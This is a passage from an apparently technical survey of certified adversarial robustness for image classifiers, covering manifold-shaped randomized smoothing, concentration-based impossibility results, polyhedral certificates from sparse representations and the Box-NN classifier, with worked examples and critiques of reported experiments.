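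The discarded components can contain enough information to identify an object, as the 55% accuracy on TinyImageNet shows. People can also recognise objects from fine detail. In a hybrid image, which combines the coarse pattern of one picture with the fine detail of another, viewers standing close see the second picture. An amplified perturbation might therefore make the cat look like a dog to a person while the classifier provably still returns "cat".

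*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses the term "invariance adversarial examples" for such inputs, where the true class changes but the prediction doesn't. The problem also occurs with ordinary norm balls. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to be robust within a norm ball were more vulnerable to these inputs than undefended classifiers.

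A larger certified volume is an improvement only where the true class stays the same. People could still recognise the images in the attack experiment, which is evidence that the class stays the same for changes of up to 32/255 per pixel value. The volume figures also count larger changes, up to the edge of the cube, and nobody has checked whether people could still recognise those images.

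## Shaping the noise by an input's nearest neighbours

Projected smoothing uses a single flat subspace, which fits poorly if images lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface (a manifold). In Randomized Manifold Smoothing, Niazi and colleagues instead fit a subspace to each input's nearest neighbours in the training data and add noise only within that subspace.

### From neighbours to an ellipsoid

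The method certifies an input x in five steps:

1. Find the k training inputs closest to x in the 2-norm.
2. Compute the neighbours' covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are the local principal directions, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the neighbours' variances along them.
3. Keep the m directions with the largest variances. Draw noise with standard deviation σ√λⱼ along each uⱼ and no noise in any other direction.
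4. Run the base classifier on the noisy copies and compute the usual lower bound p on the top class's probability. Dividing each direction by √λⱼ whitens the noise, so the certified radius in whitened coordinates is r = σΦ⁻¹(p).
5. Map this ball back to the original coordinates. It becomes an ellipsoid centred at x, with semi-axes r√λⱼ along the m directions.

Suppose the neighbours of a two-pixel image x have the covariance matrix [5 4; 4 5], with standard deviation 3 along the rising diagonal and 1 across it. If m = 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then r = 0.64, and the certified region is a line segment that extends 1.92 from x each way along the diagonal. It contains the perturbation (1.3, 1.3), which has length 1.84.

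The general theorem of Hong and colleagues requires an invertible covariance matrix, and 500 neighbours are too few to give one for an image with 150,528 values. The proof here avoids this requirement by considering only inputs that can be reached from x by moving along the m directions. On those inputs, the base classifier is a function of m numbers, so the ordinary smoothing theorem applies to it.

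### How well the neighbours describe the data

Niazi and colleagues prove two theorems about the shape of the ellipsoid. They assume that the data lie exactly on a smooth m-dimensional manifold whose reach is at least τ. (The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply or nearly touches itself.) They also assume that the neighbours all lie within a distance ρ of x, where ρ is small compared with τ, and that the distribution of the neighbours does not have heavy tails.

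The first theorem compares the neighbours' covariance matrix with an ideal one, computed from all the data near x after flattening the manifold onto its tangent space at x. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

η = C₁ρ²(√(q/k) + q/k) + C₂ρ³/τ, where q = m + ln(1/δ)

and C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. The C₁ term is the sampling error, which shrinks as k grows. The C₂ term comes from the curvature of the manifold and grows with k, because more neighbours take up more space. If η is at most a quarter of the smallest nonzero ideal variance, the estimated directions are also close to the ideal ones. Under the same condition, the second theorem places the estimated ellipsoid between a slightly smaller and a slightly larger ideal one, at least within a fixed distance of x.

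The main experiments use k = 500 and m = 500, which makes q/k at least 1, so the sampling error isn't small. The total variance of points within distance ρ of x is at most ρ², so the smallest of 500 variances is at most ρ²/500. The condition on η therefore fails unless C₁ is below 1/4,000.

The neighbours may also be too far away. Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension m of 9 to 26 for CelebA, the celebrity portraits used in the main experiments. Niazi and colleagues give the typical neighbourhood radius as proportional to (k/N)^(1/m), where k is the number of neighbours and N is the number of training inputs. With 500 neighbours out of about 200,000 images, this factor is 0.51 for m = 9 and 0.79 for m = 26, so the "local" neighbourhood spans a large part of the dataset's extent.

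The certificate is still sound, because the smoothing theorem holds for any fixed covariance matrix, however poorly it describes the data. The convergence theorems concern only whether the certified changes resemble natural variation.

### Results at equal σ

Niazi and colleagues compared their noise with isotropic noise on networks trained without either kind of noise. They used 100 noisy copies per certificate, an error rate of α = 0.001 and, for most tasks, 100 test images. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with isotropic noise before the slash and neighbour-shaped noise after it.

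| σ | CelebA | CelebA-HQ | Segmentation | Concept features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93 / 92 | 94 / 93 | 94.3 / 95.1 | 67.1 / 68.1 |
| 0.05 | 87 / 92 | 91 / 92 | 92.8 / 94.7 | 64.0 / 68.1 |
| 0.1 | 72 / 92 | 83 / 92 | 90.5 / 94.0 | 45.8 / 68.6 |
| 0.5 | 45 / 92 | 50 / 93 | 26.9 / 84.3 | 0 / 63.8 |
| 1.0 | 45 / 86 | 50 / 86 | 27.0 / 67.8 | 0 / 47.2 |

On CelebA and its high-resolution version, CelebA-HQ, the network decides whether a person is smiling. The segmentation network assigns every pixel of a portrait to one of 19 classes, such as lips or hair, and its figures are shares of pixels. The last column is for ImageNet classification from 8,192 "concept" features, most of which are zero for any given image. The noise is added to these features instead of the pixels, and the test used 5,000 images.

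For the classification tasks, these figures count every correct prediction with a radius above zero, so they mainly show how much noise of each kind the network tolerates. With 100 copies, the whitened radius can't exceed 1.5σ, or 0.75 at σ = 0.5, and a certificate needs at least 66 votes. Ordinary smoothing has the same cap on its own radius. Using up to 1,000 copies gave larger radii, but the gap in certified accuracy remained.

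Isotropic smoothing gets 45% on CelebA because, from σ = 0.2 upwards, the network labels practically every noisy copy "not smiling", which is correct for 45 of the 100 images. The average certified radius equals the cap of 1.5σ, as it would for a classifier that always returns the same class, so the 45% isn't a sign of partial robustness. Something similar happens in segmentation. Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, isotropic smoothing goes from abstaining on 40% of pixels to abstaining on 9%, while the average overlap between predicted and true regions falls from 5% to 2%.

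The lack of noise training probably explains much of this collapse. Cohen and colleagues point out that images with moderately strong isotropic noise look like nothing in an ordinary training set, so there is no reason to expect an ordinary network to classify them correctly. Their ImageNet network, trained on noisy images, still classified 57% of images correctly at σ = 0.5, with 1,000 possible classes. Neighbour-shaped noise mixes differences between real faces, which an ordinary network handles better. Training each network on the noise used to smooth it would make the comparison fairer.

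Niazi and colleagues also tested smile classifiers on kinds of faces missing from their training data. The method still certified many of these images, but accuracy fell, most clearly for faces with glasses, high cheekbones or no beard.

That last group consists of clean-shaven people, tested on a classifier trained only on bearded ones. The neighbours came from the same restricted training data, so the certified directions may not include natural variation in the missing feature, such as the shape of glasses.

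The retrieval experiment measures performance under noise and does not certify robustness. The CLIP model matches images to captions by comparing lists of numbers called embeddings, and the test set adds misleading captions with security-related words. Without noise, the correct caption ranked first for 41.3% of images. At σ = 0.1, the share was 41.5% with neighbour-shaped noise and 3.1% with isotropic noise. The embeddings have 512 dimensions, so keeping 500 directions barely restricts the noise, and most of the difference must come from the scale of the noise.

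### Results at equal noise length

On CelebA at σ = 1, the typical 2-norm is 388 for isotropic noise and 60.5 for neighbour-shaped noise. Because the same σ gives such different amounts of noise, Niazi and colleagues added two comparisons in an appendix. One uses isotropic noise scaled down to the typical 2-norm of the neighbour-shaped noise. The other uses noise of the same typical 2-norm but confines it to the retained directions, with equal variance in each. The table gives certified accuracy on CelebA in percent.

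| σ | Isotropic | Shortened | Shortened and confined | Neighbour-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |
| 2.0 | 45 | 45 | 69 | 72 |

At σ = 0.5, shortening the noise accounts for 35 of the 46 percentage points gained, confining it accounts for 9, and matching the neighbours' variances accounts for 2. At σ = 1, confining the noise accounts for 35 of the 41 points gained. Matching the variances helps little throughout, and its 2-point gain at σ = 0.5 corresponds to two of the 100 test images.

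Confinement has a larger advantage than certified accuracy shows. At σ = 0.5, the shortened isotropic noise has a standard deviation of only 0.078 in each direction, so it can certify a ball of radius 0.12 at most. Confined noise of the same length has a standard deviation of 1.35 in each of the 500 retained directions and can certify a radius of up to 2.0 within them. This maximum is 17 times as large, but the certificate no longer covers any change in the other 150,028 directions.

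No such comparison exists for the concept features, where it would matter just as much. In one example at σ = 1, neighbour-shaped noise moved the features by 5.2 and isotropic noise moved them by 90.3, which is about the length isotropic noise always has in 8,192 dimensions at this σ. Niazi and colleagues present the difference as evidence that their noise preserves meaning, but much weaker isotropic noise would also have kept the features close to the original.

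### How large the certified changes are

A whitened radius of 0.68, the average on CelebA at σ = 0.5, means that x can move 0.68 of the neighbours' standard deviation along any one principal direction. Two real faces, however, differ in hundreds of these directions at once. Whitening 500 neighbours in a space with more than 500 dimensions puts every pair of them exactly √998 ≈ 31.6 apart. The certificate therefore allows adding only about 2% of the difference between two neighbours to x at σ = 0.5, and about 4% at σ = 1.

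The noise is much larger than the certified changes, with a typical whitened length at σ = 0.5 of about 11, or 16 times the average radius. Cohen and colleagues note that this is also true of ordinary smoothing. The paper's example images, in which mouths, eyes and hair change visibly, show noisy copies rather than typical members of the certified region. Using 100,000 copies would raise the cap at σ = 0.5 from 0.75 to 1.9, which is only 6% of the difference between two neighbours.

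### Changes outside the retained directions

In the two-pixel example, the certified segment contains (1.3, 1.3) but not (0.01, −0.01), because the second perturbation points across the diagonal. Projected smoothing that retains the same direction certifies every multiple of (1, −1), because it deletes the other directions from the input, which makes its certified region an unbounded cylinder. Randomized Manifold Smoothing leaves those directions in the input without adding noise to them, so its votes don't measure how the classifier responds to changes along them.

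The paper's second convergence theorem describes the region as all z with (z − x)ᵀA(z − x) ≤ r², where A is the inverse covariance matrix within the m retained directions. Since A ignores all other directions, this set is an unbounded cylinder. But the smoothing proof covers only the flat slice of the cylinder through x, which is how the main text defines the region.

Hardly any real image lies exactly in that slice. Even the neighbours generally don't, because the retained directions come from differences among the neighbours rather than between the neighbours and x. Rounding a CelebA image to 256 brightness levels moves it by about 0.44 if brightness runs from 0 to 1, almost entirely outside the retained directions. Such a change probably wouldn't alter the network's prediction, since isotropic noise of length 7.8 reduces its accuracy only slightly. But the certificate doesn't guarantee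 this, and an adversary could choose a more harmful change of the same length.

Adding a little isotropic noise in the remaining directions would give the region some thickness, but there are so many of these directions that the total noise would be large. At σ = 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.078 in each of them would be as long in total as all the neighbour-shaped noise. With 100 copies, it would thicken the region by at most 0.12 on either side.

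*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* showed that changes in directions where the data vary little can fool ordinary networks, with less visible distortion than a standard attack with the same per-pixel limit. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. If the images that a network assigns to a class extend in nearly all the dimensions of the space, say 3,060 out of 3,072, then almost any other image is close to one of them. The paper makes this precise only for a toy model in which these sets of images are ellipsoids.

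Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial examples move away from the data. For handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold around each image by the subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from an adversarial example to this subspace was almost as large as the whole perturbation, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the subspace. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random perturbation of a 784-pixel image would also have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional subspace. Still, a certificate confined to such a subspace would miss almost all of these attacks.

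The guarantee also requires the covariance matrix computed at x to stay fixed around x, which is the disputed assumption behind UCAN's certificates. We can partly repair this here because the matrix depends on x only through the list of neighbours. Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any training image by at most t, so the list stays the same if t is less than half the gap between the distances to the k-th and the next nearest image. Within that distance, a system that recomputes the noise would use the same matrix, and the argument behind dual smoothing applies. With 500 neighbours the gap is probably tiny, and the system would need an exact search instead of the approximate one used in the experiments.

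### Changes along the data

Robustness along the data is closely related to ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues trained generators to produce realistic images of each class, then searched those images for ones that a classifier got wrong. They found some, but less easily than ordinary adversarial examples. Training the classifier on more images lowered its test error and made this search succeed less often, but had little effect on ordinary attacks. A certificate along the data is therefore better evidence of reliability on plausible new inputs than of security.

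Large changes along the data can also change the correct answer. A handwritten 5 can turn into a 6 through plausible intermediate shapes, and a classifier that still returned 5 would be wrong. Stutz and colleagues used a separate generator for each class to reduce this risk. Niazi and colleagues take neighbours from all classes, and they report that their noise alters smiles, which the classifier is supposed to detect. This is a minor problem at the certified sizes, because adding 2% of the difference between two faces will seldom turn a smile into a neutral expression. It would become serious if better sampling or training made the certified regions much larger.

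### When pixel distance finds useful neighbours

The method works best when inputs that are close in the 2-norm differ in meaningful ways. CelebA suits it because the faces are centred and aligned, so the same pixel shows roughly the same part of every face. The difference between two neighbours can then correspond to a wider mouth or darker hair.

Ordinary photographs are not aligned in this way. Shifting a striped shirt by a few pixels can change the image more, in the 2-norm, than replacing the person who wears it, so the nearest neighbours may share little more with the input than a similar background or overall brightness. Even if they include shifted copies of the same object, adding part of the difference between two copies produces a faint double image instead of a shift. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that natural images need further work for this reason, and consider learned features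 more suitable. But a guarantee for learned features covers only changes to those features, as with the dictionaries of Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues.

On CelebA at high noise levels, 250 to 750 neighbours generally worked better than 128 or 1,000, which fits the trade-off between sampling error and curvature. Reducing m while keeping k = 500 made little difference at low and moderate noise and slightly improved certified accuracy at high noise. Finding the neighbours also takes time. With nearly all the directions kept, certifying one image took about 26 seconds, of which the noisy copies took less than 8. In some runs, the neighbour search alone took more than 200 seconds.

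A generator can follow curved variation that straight directions can't. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) adds Gaussian noise to a generator's internal variables and classifies the image generated from each noisy set. The certified ball lies in the space of those variables, and moving through it can shift or bend an object if the generator has learned such changes. This certificate has a similar gap, because it covers only images that the generator can produce from the certified variables. The generator's quality is therefore critical, and Stutz and colleagues found that their own generator often produced unrealistic faces on CelebA.

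## Data concentrated near subspaces and polyhedral certificates

The methods that fit a certificate to the data assume that real inputs fill only a small part of the input space. If inputs were spread evenly, no classifier could protect most of them against small perturbations. When the data lie near several linear subspaces, a classifier can use this structure to certify regions that are polyhedra, some of which are unbounded.

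### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved the impossibility result first for inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. All other labels together then cover at least half. An isoperimetric inequality states that if we enlarge such a set by adding every point within distance ε, it ends up at least as large as an enlarged half-sphere. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere lies close to its equator, so even the enlarged half-sphere covers nearly everything. The part of the sphere where the class is safe against moves of length ε is at most a fraction

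√(π/8) × e^(−(d−1)ε²/2)

of the whole. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁻⁷.

A small area can still contain many inputs if the class is dense there. Let V be the highest density of the class relative to the uniform distribution on the sphere. A random member of the class then lies in the safe part with probability at most V times the fraction above. If it lies outside the safe part, either the classifier misclassifies it or some move of length ε changes its label.

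Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube with side 1, for which Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem. In the 2-norm, the probability that an input is misclassified or vulnerable is at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class. The exponent in their theorem has an extra factor of 2, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected. If each of ten classes were spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U would be 10. With ε = 2, all but about three inputs in a million would be misclassified or vulnerable. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 9 brightness steps out of 255 in every value.

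The formula's result depends strongly on U. A class that fits into a set of volume v must have a density of at least 1/v somewhere, so U is at least 1/v. If a class fills a smaller cube with side ½, then U = 2^d, and for d = 3,072 the formula gives a negative probability until ε reaches 26, almost half the diagonal of the full cube.

Shafahi and colleagues recognised this escape and argued that the variety of the images matters more than the number of pixels. They proved that if every pixel becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the perturbation needed to fool all classifiers becomes exactly b times as long. The images also become b times as long, so the perturbation's size relative to the image is unchanged. They then enlarged MNIST digits to 3,136 pixels and compared them with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. CIFAR-10 was far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training.

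If the data lie on a surface with no volume, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the data some volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy data. This makes U finite, but with faint noise U can still be so large that the theorem gives no information.

### Concentration as a condition for robustness

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned this exception into a condition for robustness. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if a random input has probability at most δ of being within 2-norm distance ε of a misclassified point. They call a class (C, ε, δ)-concentrated if some set of volume at most Ce^(−εd) contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability.

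If an (ε, δ)-robust classifier exists, then at least one class is provably (C, ε, δ)-concentrated, where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, then every class is (C_max, ε, Kδ)-concentrated, where C_max is the volume of the largest such region.

The proof assumes that all inputs lie in a ball B of radius 1. Let A be the region assigned to the class, and let A₋ be the set of points in A for which the ball of radius ε centered at the point lies inside A.

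1. Because the classifier is robust, at least 1 − δ of some class lies in A₋.
2. Placing a ball of radius ε around every point of A₋ gives a set that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the d-th root of this set's volume is at least the sum of the d-th roots for A₋ and for one ball. Therefore Vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(A₋)^(1/d) + ε × Vol(B)^(1/d).
3. A fits inside B, so Vol(B) is at least Vol(A). Replacing Vol(B) with Vol(A) and rearranging gives Vol(A₋) ≤ (1 − ε)^d × Vol(A) ≤ e^(−εd) × Vol(A).

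This condition is weaker than it sounds, because a set of exponentially small volume can be wide. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has about 10⁻¹⁴¹ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. The proof also assumes that the data stay at least ε away from the surface of B, so they lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is at most e^(−εd) × Vol(B). Any data that meet this assumption are therefore concentrated with C = Vol(B), whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem adds only that C can be the volume of the class's own region.

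#### Separation between classes

Concentration doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes may concentrate on the same set. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong concentration, which requires each class k to have a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability. At most γ of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. If this condition holds, an (ε, δ + γ)-robust classifier exists.

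This classifier returns k at every point that is within ε of S_k but not within ε of any other class's set. Suppose an input lies in S_k and more than 2ε from the other sets. After a move of length ε, it is still within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its label stays the same. This argument relies on the separation between the sets and makes no assumption about their volume.

A separation of ε is not enough in general, although Pal and colleagues think a better construction might need only that instead of 2ε. Suppose each of two equally common classes consists of a single point, and the points are 1.5ε apart. The midpoint is within ε of both, and any label for it is wrong for one of them, so every classifier fails on at least half of the inputs.

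Their example on the sphere shows how the impossibility theorem can fail to apply to a class. Class 1 occupies the cap of points within 0.1 of a pole. Its density rises so steeply towards the pole that every distance from it between 0 and 0.1 is equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the classifier separates the two classes along the edge of the cap.

With ε = 0.01, a member of class 1 is vulnerable only if it lies within 0.01 of the edge, which happens with probability 10%. Almost no members of class 2 lie that close to the cap, so the overall error under attack is about 5%. If class 1 were spread evenly over the same cap in 100 dimensions, about 99.997% of it would lie within 0.01 of the edge, and the same classifier would fail under attack on nearly all of it.

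#### Measurements on photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are concentrated. They fitted a box aligned with the principal components around all the images of a class and computed the λ for which the box has volume e^(−λd). For photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. With λ = 0.80, the impossibility theorem is informative only if the typical pixel value changes by about half its full range.

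The measurement needs more images than there are dimensions. The seed dataset has only 300 per class, so the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each by rotating, cropping and filtering it. These copies probably vary less than new photographs would, which would make λ too high.

Concentration did not make trained networks robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked the most robust network they had for each dataset and resolution. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed for a 90% attack success rate fell by a factor of 6 to more than 20. The perturbations still became 1.3 to 2.7 times as long in the 2-norm, because the larger images have 39 times as many values, but the images themselves became about six times as long.

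Nobody knows whether real image classes are strongly concentrated, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to check. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds that the theory doesn't show how to find the sets S_k for a real dataset. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a given classifier and a finite dataset. At least 1 − δ of the data must be points whose whole ε-neighbourhood the classifier labels correctly. This is close to the definition of robustness, and Chu notes that finding these points is NP-hard.

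### Voting among a few training points

To obtain a usable classifier, Pal, Sulam and Vidal assume that each class lies near its own low-dimensional linear subspace. Linear subspaces all pass through the origin, so the classes can't be completely separated, but the overlap may be small. In one example, two classes fill thin slabs of thickness w that cross in a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. The error under perturbations of length ε is at most w/2 + 2ε, which is 4.5% for w = 0.01 and ε = 0.02.

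The classifier stores M labelled training points s₁, …, s_M and handles a new input x in four steps:

1. Represent x by training points. Find weights c and an error e that minimise ‖c‖₁ + (λ/2)‖e‖₂², subject to x = c₁s₁ + … + c_M s_M + e. The 1-norm favours solutions in which most weights are zero, and a larger λ makes errors more expensive. (This λ is unrelated to the one that measures concentration.)
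2. Pass to the dual problem, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Here it is to maximise x·y − ‖y‖₂²/(2λ) over all vectors y with |sᵢ·y| ≤ 1 for every training point.
3. Read the dual as a projection. Its objective equals a constant minus ‖y − λx‖₂²/(2λ), so the solution is the point closest to λx in the polytope P = {y : |sᵢ·y| ≤ 1 for all i}. Each training point restricts P to the space between two parallel planes.
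4. Vote. A training point is active if the solution y lies on one of its two planes, so that |sᵢ·y| = 1. Only active points can have nonzero weights in step 1. The classifier returns the most common label among them.

Training points that lie in the same subspace as x can usually represent x with smaller weights than other points can, so the active points should mostly have the right label.

#### Why the vote stays the same

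For each active training point, let tᵢ be either sᵢ or −sᵢ, whichever satisfies tᵢ·y = 1. The certificate combines two sets:

- F(x), the face of P that contains the solution. It consists of all points of P with exactly the same active planes.
- V(x), the cone of all sums of the active tᵢ with nonnegative weights.

The prediction stays the same for every input x′ such that λx′ = f + v for some f in F(x) and v in V(x).

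To see why, compare f with any other point y of P. Every active tᵢ satisfies tᵢ·y ≤ 1 and tᵢ·f = 1, so (y − f)·tᵢ is never positive. Since v is a sum of nonnegative multiples of these tᵢ, (y − f)·v isn't positive either. Therefore

‖y − λx′‖₂² = ‖y − f‖₂² + ‖v‖₂² − 2(y − f)·v ≥ ‖y − f‖₂² + ‖v‖₂².

The right-hand side is smallest at y = f, so f is the projection of λx′. The projection lies on the same face as before, so the same training points are active and the vote has the same result.

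The certified region is unbounded because the cone V(x) is unbounded. Adding any positive multiple of an active tᵢ to x does not change the projection.

#### A case in the plane

Suppose class A lies along the horizontal axis and class B along the vertical axis, with one training point each, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The polytope P is then the square with corners at (±1, ±1). Let λ = 2 and x = (0.9, 0.1).

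The point λx = (1.8, 0.2) lies to the right of the square, and the closest point of the square is (1, 0.2) on its right edge. Only the training point of class A is active, so the classifier returns A. F(x) is the right edge without its corners, and V(x) contains all moves to the right. Together they form a horizontal strip that starts at the right edge and extends right indefinitely.

Dividing by λ gives the certified inputs, all points with x₁ ≥ 0.5 and |x₂| < 0.5. The input (0.9, 0.1) can therefore move any distance to the right, 0.4 to the left, almost 0.4 up or almost 0.6 down and stay certified. At (0.9, 0.6), the closest point of the square is a corner, both training points are active and the vote is tied. At (0.4, 0.1), λx lies inside the square and no training point is active.

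The choice of λ is a compromise. With λ = 5, the certified inputs are those with x₁ ≥ 0.2 and |x₂| < 0.2. The input can then move up to 0.7 to the left but less than 0.1 upward.

#### Soundness and reach

Every point has exactly one closest point in P, so the polyhedra for different faces fill the space without overlapping. If an attacker moves an input within its polyhedron, the classifier computes the same polyhedron for the changed input. The certificate therefore avoids the problem with input-dependent noise and needs no memory. It also holds with certainty because the method uses no random sampling.

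The proof never uses the assumption that the data lie near subspaces. If the assumption is false, the certificates remain valid, but the vote may be wrong more often and the polyhedra may be less useful.

No classifier could be robust to the full threat model that motivates the method, because it lets an attacker move x to any point within ε of any class's subspace, including the wrong class's. The polyhedron covers only some of these moves. It is also conservative, because it requires every active point to stay active, even though the result of a majority vote could stay the same after some changes. With thousands of training points, the polyhedra could be very narrow in some directions.

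Pal and colleagues derive a formula for the largest ball around x that fits inside the polyhedron, but it requires listing all the corners of F(x), which takes too much computation in high dimensions. Their experiments therefore don't show how much protection the polyhedra give against an ordinary 2-norm adversary.

### Comparison with randomized smoothing on MNIST

Pal and colleagues compared the dual classifier with randomized smoothing of a standard convolutional network. They scaled every MNIST image to length 1, used 10,000 training images and set λ = 2. The dual classifier labelled about 97% of the test images correctly.

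Smoothing's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, at a radius of about 0.06. The researchers then looked for perturbations that fool the smoothed network but stay inside the dual classifier's polyhedron. After each step of a gradient attack, they projected the image back into the polyhedron. At a perturbation length of about 0.4, the attack reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to below 10%. The dual classifier's accuracy stayed at about 97%, as the theorem guarantees.

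This confirms that the polyhedra contain perturbations that smoothing can't certify and that actually fool the smoothed network. It doesn't show that the dual classifier is more robust overall, because the attack could use only perturbations that the dual classifier was already known to withstand. The test used 100 images, and the correct digit was unclear in a few of them after the attack.

The smoothing baseline was also weak. For each certificate, it used 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 100 more to estimate that class's probability, so its radius couldn't exceed 1.5σ. A typical MNIST image has a Euclidean length of about 9 before scaling, so a radius of 0.06 corresponds to roughly 0.55 in the usual units. The best earlier MNIST result that Hong and colleagues list is a certified accuracy of 40% at radius 2.25.

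Conversely, an attack found perturbations that smoothing certifies but that change the dual classifier's prediction. The attack used only the classifier's predictions because the dual classifier isn't explicitly differentiable. In general, neither certified region contains the other. Smoothing's ball covers small perturbations in every direction, while the dual classifier's polyhedron covers large perturbations in some directions but possibly only very small ones in others.

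#### Combining the two

Pal and colleagues then smoothed the dual classifier, which gives the smoothed version a certified ball in the usual way. The polyhedron is a certificate only for the unsmoothed classifier, so neither classifier has a guarantee for the ball and polyhedron together. They nonetheless draw the two as a combined region and present this as the best of both methods.

Smoothing also multiplies the computing time. Finding the active points took 11.7 seconds per image on one processor. At that speed, the 200 noisy copies used for each certificate take 39 minutes, and the more common 100,000 copies would take almost two weeks.

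### Imperfect subspaces and mixed votes

The theory assumes that training points lie exactly on the subspaces. Real images contain noise, and handwritten digits of one class don't form a linear subspace, because the average of two 7s with different slants is a blurred double image. MNIST digits are similar enough for the vote to work well anyway. Pal and colleagues leave noisy training data and curved surfaces to future work.

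For CIFAR-10, they replaced the pixels with features from pretrained networks. Features that lie closer to a union of subspaces gave higher accuracy but matched human perception less well. As with the dictionaries of directions, these certificates cover only changes to the features.

As with projected smoothing, large certified regions can also contain changes that should alter the prediction. The majority vote allows some active training points to have the wrong label. Suppose an image of a 4 has several active 4s and one active 9. If the 9 enters the cone with a positive sign, an attacker can add any multiple of it without leaving the certified region. With a large enough multiple, the image is essentially the 9, but the classifier still provably returns 4. In the examples Pal and colleagues show, most active images are of the right digit, so the problem may be rare. A cautious user could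 certify only inputs whose active points all have the same label.

### Changes to a few features

Some attackers can change only a few pixels but can set them to any value. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) adapt the theory to this threat model in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*. They rename concentration "localization" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, the mathematical effect behind the impossibility theorem.

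The earlier proof keeps the data away from the edge of the input space. It doesn't carry over here because changing a single pixel to 1 takes any image to the edge of the cube. A different inequality, due to Michel Talagrand, shows that if a classifier withstands changes to any ε pixels with error at most δ, some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most Ce^(−ε²/d). Here C is 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to that class.

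This condition is mild when few pixels change. For MNIST, with d = 784 and ε = 13, the exponential factor is 0.81 and C is at least 1, so the set could fill most of the cube. The sufficient condition is more useful because the argument about separated sets holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the number of changed pixels.

#### The nearest-box classifier

The Box-NN classifier represents each class by several boxes. A box specifies a range of values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, since changing exactly those pixels would bring the image into the box. Box-NN returns the label of the nearest box.

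Let D₁ be the distance to the nearest box and D₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing k pixels changes each distance by at most k. In the worst case, D₁ rises by k and D₂ falls by k, so the prediction stays the same as long as

k < (D₂ − D₁)/2.

If D₁ = 10 and D₂ = 37, an attacker can set any 13 pixels to any values without changing the prediction, so the certified region contains every perturbation with at most 13 nonzero entries. This region has zero volume, like the flat regions of Niazi and colleagues, but it places no limit on the size of each change. Changes that keep a pixel inside or outside the same ranges don't affect the distances, so they don't count towards the 13.

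Pal and colleagues start with boxes that extend 0.1 to either side of randomly chosen training images and adjust them by gradient descent. The number of pixels outside their ranges gives no useful gradient, so during training they use the total amount by which pixels lie outside their ranges. They also replace the minimum over boxes with a weighted average, so that each step can adjust many boxes instead of only the nearest ones.

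#### Results

The median certified radius is the largest number of changed pixels at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. On MNIST, it was 13 for Box-NN, 8 and 10 for two certificates for classifiers that vote over randomly hidden pixels, and 9 and 12 for two certificates for classifiers that vote over fixed groups of pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 22 for Box-NN and 16 for the one competing method tested. Box-NN did worse than some of these methods when only a few pixels changed, so its advantage at larger radii comes with lower ordinary accuracy.

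Box-NN's lead on MNIST may be slightly too large. The theorem certifies an image for 13 changes only if (D₂ − D₁)/2 is greater than 13, but the evaluation formula also counts images where it equals 13. Those images are certified for only 12 changes. If they affect the median, Box-NN's result would be 12, the same as the best competitor's.

Pal and colleagues tested only these two small datasets and found boxes harder to train on more complicated images. Every box has to be aligned with the pixel axes so that the distance is easy to compute. Such boxes suit centred digits, where a given pixel has a similar role in many images. If an object can appear anywhere in a photograph, almost any pixel can take almost any value, so a class may need very many boxes.

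## Gaussian class models in a learned representation

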